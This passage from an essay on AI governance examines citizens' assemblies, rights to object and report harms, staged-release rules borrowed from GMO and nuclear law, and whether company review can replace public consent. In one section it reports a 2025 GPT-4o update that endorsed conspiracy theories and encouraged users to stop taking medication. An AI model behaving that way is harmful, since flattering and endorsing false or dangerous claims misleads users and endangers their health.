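Trust is also harder to establish among more developers. If six developers are each 90% likely to hold back, independently, the chance that all five of a developer's rivals will hold back is only 59% (0.9⁵). If a single defector spoils the slowdown, a developer facing those odds should race under the first set of payoffs.

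The proposal depends on whether the real payoffs resemble a stag hunt, and the governments' behaviour so far is discouraging. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece, recounts that Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition". In GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), the political analyst Ian Bremmer says that neither side is willing to slow down, even though the two governments discussed a channel for talks on AI. This doesn't settle the matter, because players in a stag hunt also fail to cooperate when they distrust one another. A better test would be whether either government would still want to race if it could verify that the other had slowed. A government that wants a permanent military lead might well still want to race.

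Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness that every side finds credible. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could provide some verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so the evaluators' reports cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly is meant to supply the credibility. It would work through assurance rather than coercion, so its effect would depend on whether governments and developers believed it.

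Lay members would have to rely on technical inspectors to tell whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace. They would contribute most by choosing those inspectors or setting the thresholds, because companies now do both. It would be harder to keep an assembly independent of governments. A random draw of 100 people from the whole world would include about 17 from China and four from the United States. It is hard to see how organisers could recruit the Chinese members without their government's permission, or how the US government could be sure that those members spoke freely.

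The proposal concerns how fast developers improve their models, which is closely related to release but distinct from it. A developer could keep to an agreed pace and still skip a stage in its release schedule. An assembly on pace would not have ruled on whether Fable 5's safeguards met Anthropic's stage condition unless its mandate also covered release.

### Landemore's three-tier consultation

A month earlier, Landemore had published a different plan, which would ask the world's population what AI is for. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, leading to a global citizens' assembly, but doubts there is time. Her plan therefore starts with the fastest method and adds slower and better ones as time allows:

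- **A consultation by chatbot.** AI companies would ask their users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft within months, with separate results for each region where opinions differ.
- **An online deliberation.** Participants would talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and could correct or replace parts of the draft.
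- **Citizens' assemblies.** Countries and regions would hold their own, with referendums where possible. A concluding global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, could then ratify, amend or replace the text.

The result would be a "global constitution for AI". No court could enforce it, and Landemore compares its force to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and which states damage their reputations by violating. She also expects that countries and companies that refused to take part would risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power. Other countries would have to agree on these exclusions, and they would be unlikely to punish the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

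Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the chatbot consultation. She cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 leading models with a survey of people in 88 countries, which found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and covered a narrower range of moral views than people's. If such models summarised the consultation answers, the draft could shift towards the models' values. She suggests using several models, which would give people a record of disagreements to check, although a few companies would still control all the models.

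She also concedes that a draft based on an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of voiding the constitutions. The comparison works reasonably well for a statement of principles, which people can amend, but it would be much weaker for a decision to release a model's weights, because the people left out could not reverse it later.

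Landemore's constitution would mainly cover how AI should behave and what purposes it should serve. It could affect releases indirectly, for example by naming abilities that no public model should have. Developers would still decide whether a particular model had those abilities and whether its safeguards were good enough.

### Frazier's council and federal contracts

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller body, a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The council would choose three constitutions of the kind Anthropic uses for Claude, and developers would have to train a model on one of them before selling it to the federal government.

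The council would choose among constitutions submitted by AI companies, universities, nonprofit research organisations, and members of the public who collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. CAISI, the testing body in the Commerce Department, would check each submission for gaps and undue risks and evaluate how models trained on it performed. The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years, though CAISI could call the council back sooner if new capabilities made one inadequate. The next council could keep, amend or replace them.

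No developer would have to comply, but one that refused would give up federal contracts. Frazier expects few to refuse, and thinks large companies and nonprofits would come to prefer models that met the same standard. Because the incentive is financial, it is stronger than the reputational pressure in Landemore's plan. It is weakest for developers that sell little to the government, or that publish open weights and don't need customers.

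CAISI would have a lot of influence over the council. It would analyse the candidates, decide when new capabilities justified a special session, and probably help prepare the briefing. A White House that wanted a particular result could pressure CAISI without interfering with the lottery. The council would be safer if it could call its own witnesses and meet on its own initiative.

Frazier's proposal concerns model behaviour, so a developer could adopt an approved constitution and still release the model too early. But the government could also buy only from developers that keep to a published release schedule. A council of this kind could rule on requests to override the schedule.

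### Assemblies linked to the United Nations

A permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024, alongside a United Nations summit, with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. Patel and Wilson, who both work on the project, write in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025) that the assembly would deal with climate first and planned to start deliberating on AI in early 2026. Its design draws on an options paper whose recommendations included "institutional docking", which presumably means formal links to bodies that can act on the results.

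The Citizens' Track on AI, a related campaign supported by about 30 organisations, aims to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies.

The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reports that the Global Dialogue will bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society on 3 and 4 May 2027. Even if the Citizens' Track wins a formal place there, its assemblies would advise a discussion forum that cannot order a developer to delay anything. Their mandate would also be AI governance in general. They could ask governments to give the public a say over releases, but would not have that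 say themselves.

An early global assembly could do harm. The forum post *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. Politicians might have cited that conclusion for decades. An assembly on AI could do similar damage if it met once, before the main risks were clear, and nobody reopened the question. A standing body with regular renewals, like Frazier's council, could at least correct its conclusions.

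### The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence

The United States has had one national assembly on AI, a research project that no government agency commissioned. According to Brookings, an American think tank, the political scientist Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran it with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that 40 randomly selected adults from 21 states met by video over eight days. They ranged from college students to retirees and came from across the political spectrum.

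Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists explained how AI systems work and how the law treated them. The members then considered systems that use browsing and search histories, health records, images of faces, or administrative records. In health care, for example, they weighed better diagnosis against the risk of wrong or discriminatory results.

Members reached firmer conclusions on responsibility. They held individual users responsible for misuse, but more of them thought developers and the organisations deploying a system should answer for the harm it causes. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to determine who was accountable. Members also agreed that a violation of human or civil rights is a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct".

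Members of the assembly did not want developers to judge responsibility for harm that their own systems had caused. That view bears on company review, although nobody asked the assembly whether a developer should release a particular model. Members could consistently object to developers being the only judges of whether a system is safe enough to release, though they would not necessarily do so.

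Forty is a small number of members for a national assembly. Twenty-nine states had no members, and a simple lottery would have had a 13% chance of leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population. The results are good evidence that such an assembly can deliberate respectfully and find common ground on AI, but rather weak evidence of what the whole country would conclude. At the end, nearly all the members said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does, but assessing a safety case is much harder than that.

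Zhang recommends that federal agencies explore using assemblies when making AI policy and rules. She also wants the National Science Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities to fund the assemblies and independent evaluations, which would keep the projects free of corporate interests.

### Dividing the work between assemblies and experts

An assembly that needs days or weeks to deliberate is poorly suited to responding to a newly discovered jailbreak. The forum post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* addresses this problem by splitting AI governance into four tasks and giving assemblies only some of them.

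Assemblies would decide in advance which values matter and how much risk society should accept. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. Officials would choose how to respond to an emergency, within limits that an assembly had helped to set. An assembly would later review whether everyone had acted legitimately.

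Suppose an assembly had met in early 2026, before the government suspended Fable 5, and set three limits on emergency powers. Officials could suspend a public model for up to 14 days, they would have to publish the type of danger within 48 hours, and they could extend the order only if independent testers confirmed that danger. The government could still have acted within hours on 12 June, but it would have had to state its concern publicly by 14 June, and the order would have expired on 26 June unless testers had confirmed the danger. The assembly would then have reviewed the episode with access to the evidence, and could have asked whether officials had treated Anthropic differently from OpenAI.

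The same method could govern overrides by companies. An assembly could decide in advance that a competitor's launch is never enough reason to skip a stage, or is enough only when the new model would help defenders more than attackers. Company staff or outside experts would then apply the rule to each case.

The division between public judgments about values and expert judgments about facts is not clear-cut, because experts often disagree about the facts by more than the public disagrees about values. Suppose an assembly accepts a one in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to a catastrophe. One team of testers estimates the chance at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000. Whoever chooses between the estimates then decides whether the model falls within the assembly's limit. An assembly could anticipate this by adding a rule for disagreement, such as always using the highest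 estimate from three independent teams, but it would have to know how often and by how much such estimates conflict.

A review after release also has limited force because it cannot recall weights that a developer has already published, though it can lead to better rules and embarrass officials who broke the old ones. For irreversible releases, the assembly would have to do its main work beforehand.

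### Unelected and unaccountable

Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians* argues that electoral democracy is beyond repair and that ordinary people should govern in place of politicians. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation, accuses her of trying to rescue the democratic idea by "wringing the democracy out of it". A vote for mayor or president gives people some control over those who govern them, and choosing leaders by lottery takes that control away.

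The low odds of serving give this objection some force. If Frazier's council drew 100 new members every two years from about 270 million American adults, a person would live through about 30 councils in 60 years of adult life and have roughly a one in 90,000 chance of ever serving. Everyone has the same chance, but almost everyone will spend their whole life under decisions made by people they cannot remove. Members who make a reckless decision serve out their term and leave like any other member.

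Defenders reply that the incentives of elections are part of the problem. Chwalisz blames these incentives for short-term thinking and dependence on donors, and voters can remove an official for delaying a popular product as well as for an AI disaster. Assembly members can instead answer to the public by publishing their evidence and reasons and declaring their interests. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, would also put former assembly members on the body that governs a global process, to create what they call mutual accountability. Landemore's later plan adds referendums where possible, which would give everyone else a vote on the result.

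Comparing assemblies with existing arrangements also strengthens the defenders' case. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and the officials who suspended Fable 5 were unelected. An assembly could be less accountable than a parliament and still improve on a decision that a chief executive now makes alone.

This reply is convincing for an assembly that shares power with elected institutions. A legislature could create the assembly by law, define its mandate and overrule it by a public vote, so citizens would keep their ordinary means of control. The reply is less convincing for an assembly that replaces those institutions, as in Landemore's book. A global assembly has the separate problem that no world legislature exists to authorise or overrule it.

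Elections also involve the rest of the population in the argument, whereas an assembly may educate only the 100 people who take part. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on selection by lot and deliberation, and would focus instead on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A developer could cite an assembly's approval of a release even if most of the people at risk had never heard of the assembly. Broadcasting the hearings and taking submissions from outsiders would help, but people who disagreed with the result could challenge it only if the law gave them a way to do so.

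## The case for legal rights to comment, object and report

A citizens' assembly of 100 people may overlook problems that a release causes for people outside it. Advocates of legal rights want affected people to be able to raise such problems themselves, before and after a release, without waiting for an invitation. The decision-maker could still reject an objection, but would have to consider it, give reasons and, in some cases, defend the decision in court.

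Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that decisions about AI should be publicly contestable, meaning that outsiders can challenge them and the people in charge have to respond. They think nobody can permanently settle what the public interest requires, because people disagree about it and general-purpose models keep acquiring new uses. They would keep polls and assemblies but add separate ways to object.

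### How orderly consultation can hide conflict

A poll shows what most people want, and most people may overlook a danger that only a few face. For example, nearly everyone wants to be free from harassment, but a majority who rarely experience it may see no problem with an image generator that makes it easy to harass a small minority.

Deliberation may not correct this, even though it is meant to make people listen to one another. Cohen and Suzor argue that a group can reach consensus because the people who would have disagreed were not in the room, or because the organiser kept the divisive question off the agenda. Either can happen without the company intending it. Collective Constitutional AI had both problems on a small scale, since it screened out people who didn't follow AI and dropped statements that divided the participants. Both choices were defensible, but anyone who read only the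 finished constitution would not know about the disagreement.

Well-run assemblies can publish minority opinions and call witnesses, so this criticism applies more to company consultations. But people outside an assembly still have no right to require it to hear them.

Cohen and Suzor think people can object effectively only if they can organise, no single body holds all the power, and the public doesn't rely on the company alone for information.

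Organising matters because one person's complaint about one answer rarely reveals a general fault, and most complaint procedures accept only individual cases. Lawsuits on behalf of a group don't solve this problem, because claimants must show a recognised legal wrong and, in some countries, a concrete injury, which excludes many objections to a release that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Cohen and Suzor would admit groups by objective criteria instead of by invitation, and consider letting members of standards bodies publish dissenting opinions.

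Dividing power means that several people inside and outside a company check one another. Cohen and Suzor give the example of a drug company whose chief executive must sign off when a production manager overrules an adverse finding by quality control. An AI developer could similarly require its chief executive's signature to skip a stage against the advice of the head of testing, which would leave a record for regulators. The head of testing would need protection against dismissal, because companies have often ignored or got rid of their internal critics. Google dismantled an AI ethics board after employees challenged some of the appointments. Members of a similar board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned en masse when the company failed to consult them about plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools.

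Without independent information, objectors can only dispute the company's account. Cohen and Suzor suggest independent audits, public incident reports, and a right to request documents from companies, like the right many countries provide for government documents. Several channels for raising problems work better than one. It took complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman, Senate inquiries and finally a royal commission to expose the errors and illegality of "robodebt", an Australian government scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts.

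### Rights to take part in other fields

European law already requires a form of staged release for genetically modified organisms. Under the "step by step" principle in the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a developer should reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only if evaluation of the earlier steps supports the next one. According to the directive, living organisms can reproduce and cross borders, and their effects may be irreversible. The same is true of published model weights. A developer needs a national authority's written consent before a field trial and again before sale, and the public can comment each time. AMI's *EU Directive on the Deliberate Release into the Environment* notes that the European Commission has proposed amending the directive as part of a European Biotech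 Act.

The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European governments signed in 1998, covers permits for refineries, nuclear power stations and other projects that affect the environment. Its full text appears in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005). The United Nations' later *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* has separate rules for genetically modified organisms.

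The United States has not joined the Convention, but it has its own hearings. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2013) describes the open hearing at meetings of the expert committees that advise the agency on medicines and other products. Section 189 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives people a right to request a hearing on a nuclear licence.

| Procedure | Who may take part | When | What they can see | Must the decider give reasons? | Can a court review the result? |
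|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive on GMOs (2001 text) | Any member of the public | Before consent, with a "reasonable" period for trials and 30 days for products | A summary and the risk assessment | Yes for refusing a product, and assessment reports on products are public either way | The directive has no rule on this |
| Aarhus Convention, Article 6 | Anyone may comment, and people with an interest also get notice and documents | Early, while all options are open | All relevant information, with exceptions such as trade secrets and public security | Yes, and it must take "due account" of comments | Yes, if the challenger has a sufficient interest or an impaired right |
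| Aarhus amendment on GMOs | Any member of the public | Before the decision, within a reasonable time | A summary, any available assessment report and the risk assessment | Yes | Mostly a matter for national law |
| US drug advisory committee | Any interested person except the product's sponsor, which presents separately | For at least an hour at each meeting, if enough people want to speak | What the committee hears in open session | Not to the speakers | Only under general administrative law |
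| US nuclear licence hearing | Anyone whose interests the licence may affect | After public notice of the application | The application and relevant documents, some under a confidentiality order | Yes | Yes, in a federal appeals court |

The Convention grants its rights regardless of citizenship, nationality or residence. A similar treaty for AI could have given a say to the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. However, the Convention lets governments exempt projects that serve national defence, and the US government would probably have claimed one.

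The treaty gives the public weaker rights in decisions about GMOs. The original text applied Article 6 to these decisions only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". Governments agreed in 2005 to make consultation compulsory, but the amendment took effect only on 20 April 2025 (United Nations, 2025). The amendment requires governments to "endeavour" to take account of comments, while Article 6 requires them to do so. It also moves GMO decisions out of Article 6, to which the treaty's main right to go to court applies.

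The drug hearing is the easiest to join and has the least force. According to the regulation on FindLaw, speakers request a slot in advance, the FDA can make people with common interests share one, and only committee members may question speakers. The Code of Federal Regulations allows closed sessions for protected data, but requires presenters to use the open part for any summary that isn't protected. The committee then advises the FDA, which decides.

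These rules guarantee an hour at each meeting, but the FDA's procedures let the commissioner decide whether a committee should hold a hearing at all. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* reports that the number of meetings fell by 65% from 2024 to 2025. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* quotes analysts who found no new meetings since their August 2025 update and attributed this largely to the FDA's decision that September to phase out committees for individual drug applications. The agency has relied more on expert panels it convenes itself, and *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) reports that two scholars think these may break the law on advisory committees. At the end of September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced a nationwide drive to recruit a wider range of people to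 its committees, but this doesn't oblige the commissioner to call a meeting.

A nuclear hearing is much harder to get and gives people much more power. People who live near a proposed reactor can become parties to the case, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have long required them to identify specific faults in the application and support their claims with facts or expert opinion. If the licensing board admits their objection, they can obtain documents, present evidence and eventually go to court.

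### What would carry over to AI

Most of these rights depend on an authority ruling on an application. An American AI developer doesn't need a licence, so there is no application for the public to comment on. A law could give the public a chance to comment without creating a licence, by requiring a developer to file a public notice before each new stage or, as a less burdensome option, only before an override. People would send their comments to the developer and a public agency, and the developer would have to publish a reply before going ahead. A court could then check whether the developer had given notice, replied to serious objections and followed its own schedule. But it would struggle to enforce a condition as vague as requiring safeguards to be "strong and precise enough". Cohen and Suzor make the general point that courts can intervene only where there are limits they can apply,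 so developers would first have to write more specific conditions.

The public can participate even if developers keep some information secret. Under the GMO directive, a company must justify any request for confidentiality, and the authority decides. Some information can never be confidential, including the intended uses, the monitoring and emergency plans, and the environmental risk assessment. An AI law could require publication of who will get a model, how the developer would withdraw it, and the conclusions of the risk assessment. It would have to allow more redaction than the directive does, because a full assessment might reveal how to defeat a filter. Objectors with a strong case could see some of the redacted material under an order not to disclose it, as parties to nuclear hearings do.

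Speed is a harder problem. Under the directive, an authority has 90 days to rule on a field trial, and public consultation can extend that by up to 30 days. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its public warning. A 30-day comment period starting at the warning would have delayed the release by only three days, but people would have had to comment before OpenAI had classed the model as Critical or finished its safeguards. A 90-day procedure would have delayed the release until November.

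In an emergency, governments need to act first and hear objections afterwards. The directive allows a member state to restrict a GMO provisionally if new evidence suggests that it is dangerous. The state must immediately give its reasons to the European Commission and the other member states, and a European decision normally follows within 60 days. Under a similar rule, the US government could have suspended Fable 5 just as quickly, but would have had to explain the danger to someone outside the administration.

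Frequent updates would overwhelm any procedure that required a hearing for each one. Other fields separate routine changes from important ones. The Aarhus amendment lets governments skip consultation on a trial if they have already approved a comparable release and have enough experience with the organism. American nuclear law lets the regulator put a licence change into effect before a hearing if it finds that the change poses no significant hazard. An AI law could exempt routine updates and require notice when a developer adds a dangerous capability, widens access or removes a safeguard. But some updates that look routine turn out to be harmful, and people commenting before a release won't catch those.

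### Pooling people's reports of harm

In April 2025 OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI noticed the problem because it was widespread and easy to turn into popular posts. Posts about a fault that affected only people with a rare disease might never have spread in the same way. They propose that each AI product have a permanent system for collecting reports of bad experiences and looking for patterns in them. Existing incident databases mostly collect news stories about many systems, and bug bounties usually deal with one fault at a time.

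The method, which they call aggregated individual reporting, works as follows:

1. An administrator chooses the system to monitor and decides who may report. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a government agency or charity. For a chatbot, users' relatives might also be able to report.
2. People describe specific experiences and attach evidence, such as a transcript of the chat.
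3. The administrator pools the reports over time and looks for patterns. The US reporting system for vaccines, for example, checks whether a side effect appears more often than its usual rate, as inflammation of the heart did after Covid-19 vaccination.
4. If the pattern meets a given condition, the administrator acts. For dangerous behaviour in ChatGPT, Dai and colleagues suggest going back to the previous version and investigating why internal tests missed the fault.

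An invented example shows how this could trigger a return to an earlier stage. Suppose that a developer first gives a model to 500,000 people, and an agency receives five reports a week that the model told someone to stop taking a medicine. The developer then opens it to a million people, so the agency expects ten reports a week if nothing else has changed. It receives 25. If reports arrive independently, the chance of getting at least that many in a given week is:

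P(X ≥ 25), with a mean of 10 ≈ 0.00005, or about one in 21,000

The agency needs a strict threshold because it checks many kinds of complaint at once. If it tracked 200 kinds like this one every week, it would make 10,400 comparisons a year. Chance alone would then cause about 520 false alarms a year at a threshold of one in 20, but only about one every two years at a threshold of one in 21,000.

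The law could require the developer to stop adding users as soon as the alarm went off. If the developer couldn't explain the increase within a week, it would have to go back to the original 500,000 users, or to the previous version, until it had fixed the fault. An outside agency should run such a system, because a developer that ran its own could change the threshold or ignore the alarm.

An alarm doesn't prove that the model caused the harm. A newspaper article may prompt more people to report, new users may ask more medical questions than the old ones did, or a competitor could organise false reports. Somebody therefore has to investigate before a long withdrawal, as health officials do with vaccines.

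More seriously, people can report only harms they notice and can connect to the model. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack usually can't tell whether the attacker used Fable 5. Pooled reports are therefore much better for detecting bad advice, discrimination or emotional dependence than for detecting the cyberattacks and biological weapons that developers mainly worry about when they release a model in stages.

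### Writing the rules together

Somebody also has to decide how many reports count as too many. In co-governance, agencies, companies and affected groups make rules like this together. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, proposes it for AI. It would give members of the public some control over the agenda and the decision, while a right to comment only lets them respond to somebody else's proposal.

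The chapter argues that everyone should help govern AI because AI will affect everyone's daily life. It also takes support for open-source AI as evidence that people want power over the technology to be widely shared. That inference is rather weak, since people may like open models because they are cheap or easy to modify. The argument from daily life is better, although it leaves open who should represent billions of people in a negotiation.

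A joint council could write the conditions for each stage of a release and the reporting thresholds every year. Its members might come from a public agency, the developers, patients' organisations and the maintainers of open-source software. Anyone could then use their legal rights to object if a developer broke the rules. Cohen and Suzor similarly suggest that lawmakers let public interest groups negotiate ground rules directly with companies. But they note that industry has long dominated the bodies that write technical standards, where newcomers have to learn procedures that favour established members. Industry could also come to dominate a joint council unless outsiders had their own technical staff and could set part of the agenda.

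### Organised interests and delay

A right that is open to everyone is most useful to people with time, money and lawyers. According to Fierce Biotech, a senior FDA official told reporters that drug companies put a lot of effort into "curating speakers" for advisory committees, and that the meetings were slow and costly. The official was defending an agency that had cut back on these meetings, but the complaint about speakers is plausible. At a hearing on an AI release, the developer could bring satisfied customers, and a competitor could fund a group that opposed the launch.

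However, companies also lobby when there is no hearing. In August 2026, White House officials explained their unpublished review framework to invited companies, and nobody else could hear or answer what those companies said. Cohen and Suzor argue that coordination is a normal part of politics and becomes a problem when it is hidden. The organisers of a hearing could require speakers to say who paid for them, and could fund groups that have no money. The agency should also treat 1,000 copies of the same letter as one argument. These measures would reduce, but not remove, the advantage of organised interests.

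Delay does the most harm when a comment period holds back a defensive tool like Mythos Preview. A fixed deadline limits this harm, and a law could let trusted defenders use the model during the comment period. Lawsuits are a bigger danger, since a case can outlast the few months before a developer replaces a model. Courts could let most hosted releases proceed during a case, because the developer can still withdraw the model if it loses. They could reserve injunctions for irreversible releases, such as the publication of weights.

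Limiting who can sue would also prevent delay. In 2024 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors and medical associations that brought it had not shown that the rules injured them. But a similar test would block many lawsuits over AI releases, including those on behalf of people who don't know they are at risk. The Aarhus Convention avoids this problem by treating qualified environmental groups as having a sufficient interest to sue. Without a rule of that kind, courts would hear mostly from developers, who can easily show that a delay has cost them money.

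## Whether company review can replace public consent to skip a stage

A right to comment or sue lets people object to a release, but it leaves open whether a developer needs their agreement. That question matters most for an override, because the developer is dropping a check it had thought necessary. The developer will usually argue that its staff have reviewed the model and found it safe enough without the check.

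The medical case *Mohr v. Williams* (1905) helps explain why a good company review may not replace public consent. Anna Mohr agreed to let a surgeon operate on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, he found that her left ear was in a worse state, and her family doctor, who was in the room, agreed. The surgeon operated on the left ear instead. The Supreme Court of Minnesota accepted that he had operated skilfully but held that he had no right to operate on that ear without her permission.

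### From a safe result to a right to decide

The argument against letting company review stand in for consent has six steps:

1. An override exposes people outside the company to risks that the skipped stage might have revealed or reduced.
2. Company review can estimate these risks and compare them with a standard, such as a limit on how often the model helps with an attack.
3. Tests can't tell the company what the limit should be, because that depends on how much harm people should bear in return for which benefits.
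4. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others needs their agreement, or permission from an institution entitled to act for them.
5. A company's reviewers get their authority from the company.
6. So even an excellent review doesn't entitle the company to impose the risk.

Two companies with different views on strict guardrails could look at the same test results and still disagree about whether to release a model. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". He was explaining how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differs from Anthropic's.

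The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. It is too strong as a claim about every risk, since drivers put pedestrians at risk every day without asking them, but it is plausible for risks that are large, one-sided and hard to avoid. The legal scholar George Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) separates risks that people impose on one another about equally, as drivers do, from risks that one party mainly imposes on another. Someone can use an AI model to attack a hospital that never bought one, and the hospital poses no comparable danger to the developer. Drivers also have to obey speed limits and licensing rules that legislatures made.

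Another objection is that authority doesn't need consent. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that, roughly, one person has authority over another if the other would act better on her own reasons by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. On this view, a developer that understands its model far better than anyone else might have authority over its release. However, its expertise doesn't extend to the limit in the third step, and it profits from going ahead, which gives the public a reason not to defer to it. David Estlund objects more generally in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that being right about what to do doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for others.

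The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies a similar distinction to AI companies. He points out that social media platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but still faced a crisis over why a few firms should set the rules. In his view, a court-like body such as Meta's Oversight Board can improve how a company uses its power, but can't justify the company having that power. The same seems true of embedded evaluators, who may make a review more honest without giving the company a right to impose the remaining risk.

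### What consent requires

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp treat a patient's consent as an act of authorisation. The patient must understand what she is permitting, intend to permit it, and not be controlled by others. When a decision affects a whole population, consent must also come from people entitled to give it. The table compares these conditions, and the practical conditions that follow from them, with what company review provides.

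| Condition | What an override would need | What company review provides |
|---|---|---|
| The right people agree | Agreement from those at risk, or from a body entitled to act for them | Agreement from executives, and sometimes from directors or trustees |
| They know the risks | The important facts, in a form they can understand | Better evidence than anyone else has, though the public may see it only on the day of release |
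| They can refuse | A refusal that stops the override and doesn't cost them much | Executives can refuse, but outsiders cannot |
| They agree beforehand | Time to answer before the release | A review beforehand, though often no public notice |
| They agree to this particular act | Permission that covers skipping this stage | Findings about this model, but nobody's permission |
| They can change their minds | A way for them to end access | The company can switch off a hosted model, but the public can't make it do so |

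Company review is most useful for the information it provides, and public consent would be worth little without that information. People who approved skipping a stage without reliable test results would be guessing.

Consent is harder to apply to a population than to a patient. Mohr could refuse an operation, but if eight billion people each had a veto, any one of them could block a release. In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argues that people who form a political community agree to accept its majority's decisions. On this view, someone who votes against a release and loses has still agreed to let the majority decide.

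In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume wrote that a poor labourer who can't afford to leave his country doesn't consent to its government by staying, any more than a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. This is a problem for anyone who criticises companies for lacking consent, because governments don't strictly have it either. But democratic governments have another justification. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano bases their authority on the equal say they give each citizen. Company review doesn't meet this easier standard either, because it gives outsiders no say.

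### Accepting terms of service

A developer could say that its users consented when they accepted its terms of service. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), A. John Simmons argues that people's silence or conduct can count as consent only if they know they are being asked, have a reasonable and clearly limited time to object, can object easily, and would not face very harmful consequences for objecting.

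Terms of service can meet these conditions for a subscription price, but not for an override. The developer doesn't use the terms to ask users whether it should skip a stage, and most users accept them after the model is already available. Someone whose employer requires the tool may also face serious consequences for refusing. People who never use the product haven't accepted any terms, though an attack could harm them just as much.

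People's use of a product is also poor evidence that they approve of it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 50% of Americans called AI good for them personally, while 57% called it bad for society. At least 7% must have held both views, and a count of satisfied users would record them as supporters.

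### What reasonable people would agree to

Philosophers have often judged rules by asking what people would accept under fair conditions. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society. A developer that wants to skip a stage could run a similar test by asking whether people would agree to skip it if they didn't know whether they would be shareholders, customers or victims of an attack.

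This is a good way to find unfair rules, such as an override that benefits only shareholders. But Ronald Dworkin pointed out in "The Original Position" (1973) that a hypothetical agreement is not even a weak form of agreement. Even if he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, nobody could make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. What people would have agreed to may be evidence that a rule is fair, but it doesn't bind them.

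Companies would also reach different answers, and someone still has to choose between them. Altman presumably thinks reasonable people would accept some bad outcomes in return for the benefits, but a more cautious executive could sincerely think they wouldn't.

Hypothetical consent is more convincing when there is no time to ask. The court in Mohr's case recognised that a surgeon may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency. A developer that discovered an attack in progress could presume consent to give a defensive model to the organisations under attack. A competitor's earlier launch would be a much weaker reason to presume consent to a general release.

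### Delegation through law

A legislature can authorise others, even the company itself, to make decisions. American carmakers already make such decisions about their own vehicles, though only under public standards. Locke thought a legislature may not hand over its law-making power, because the people gave it power to make laws, not to create other lawmakers. Applied to AI, this suggests a legislature could let developers apply a limit on risk but would have to set the limit itself.

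Many people may well be willing to leave decisions about advanced AI to experts, provided the experts don't work for the developer. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, American adults most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine how advanced AI develops. Technology companies came fourth.

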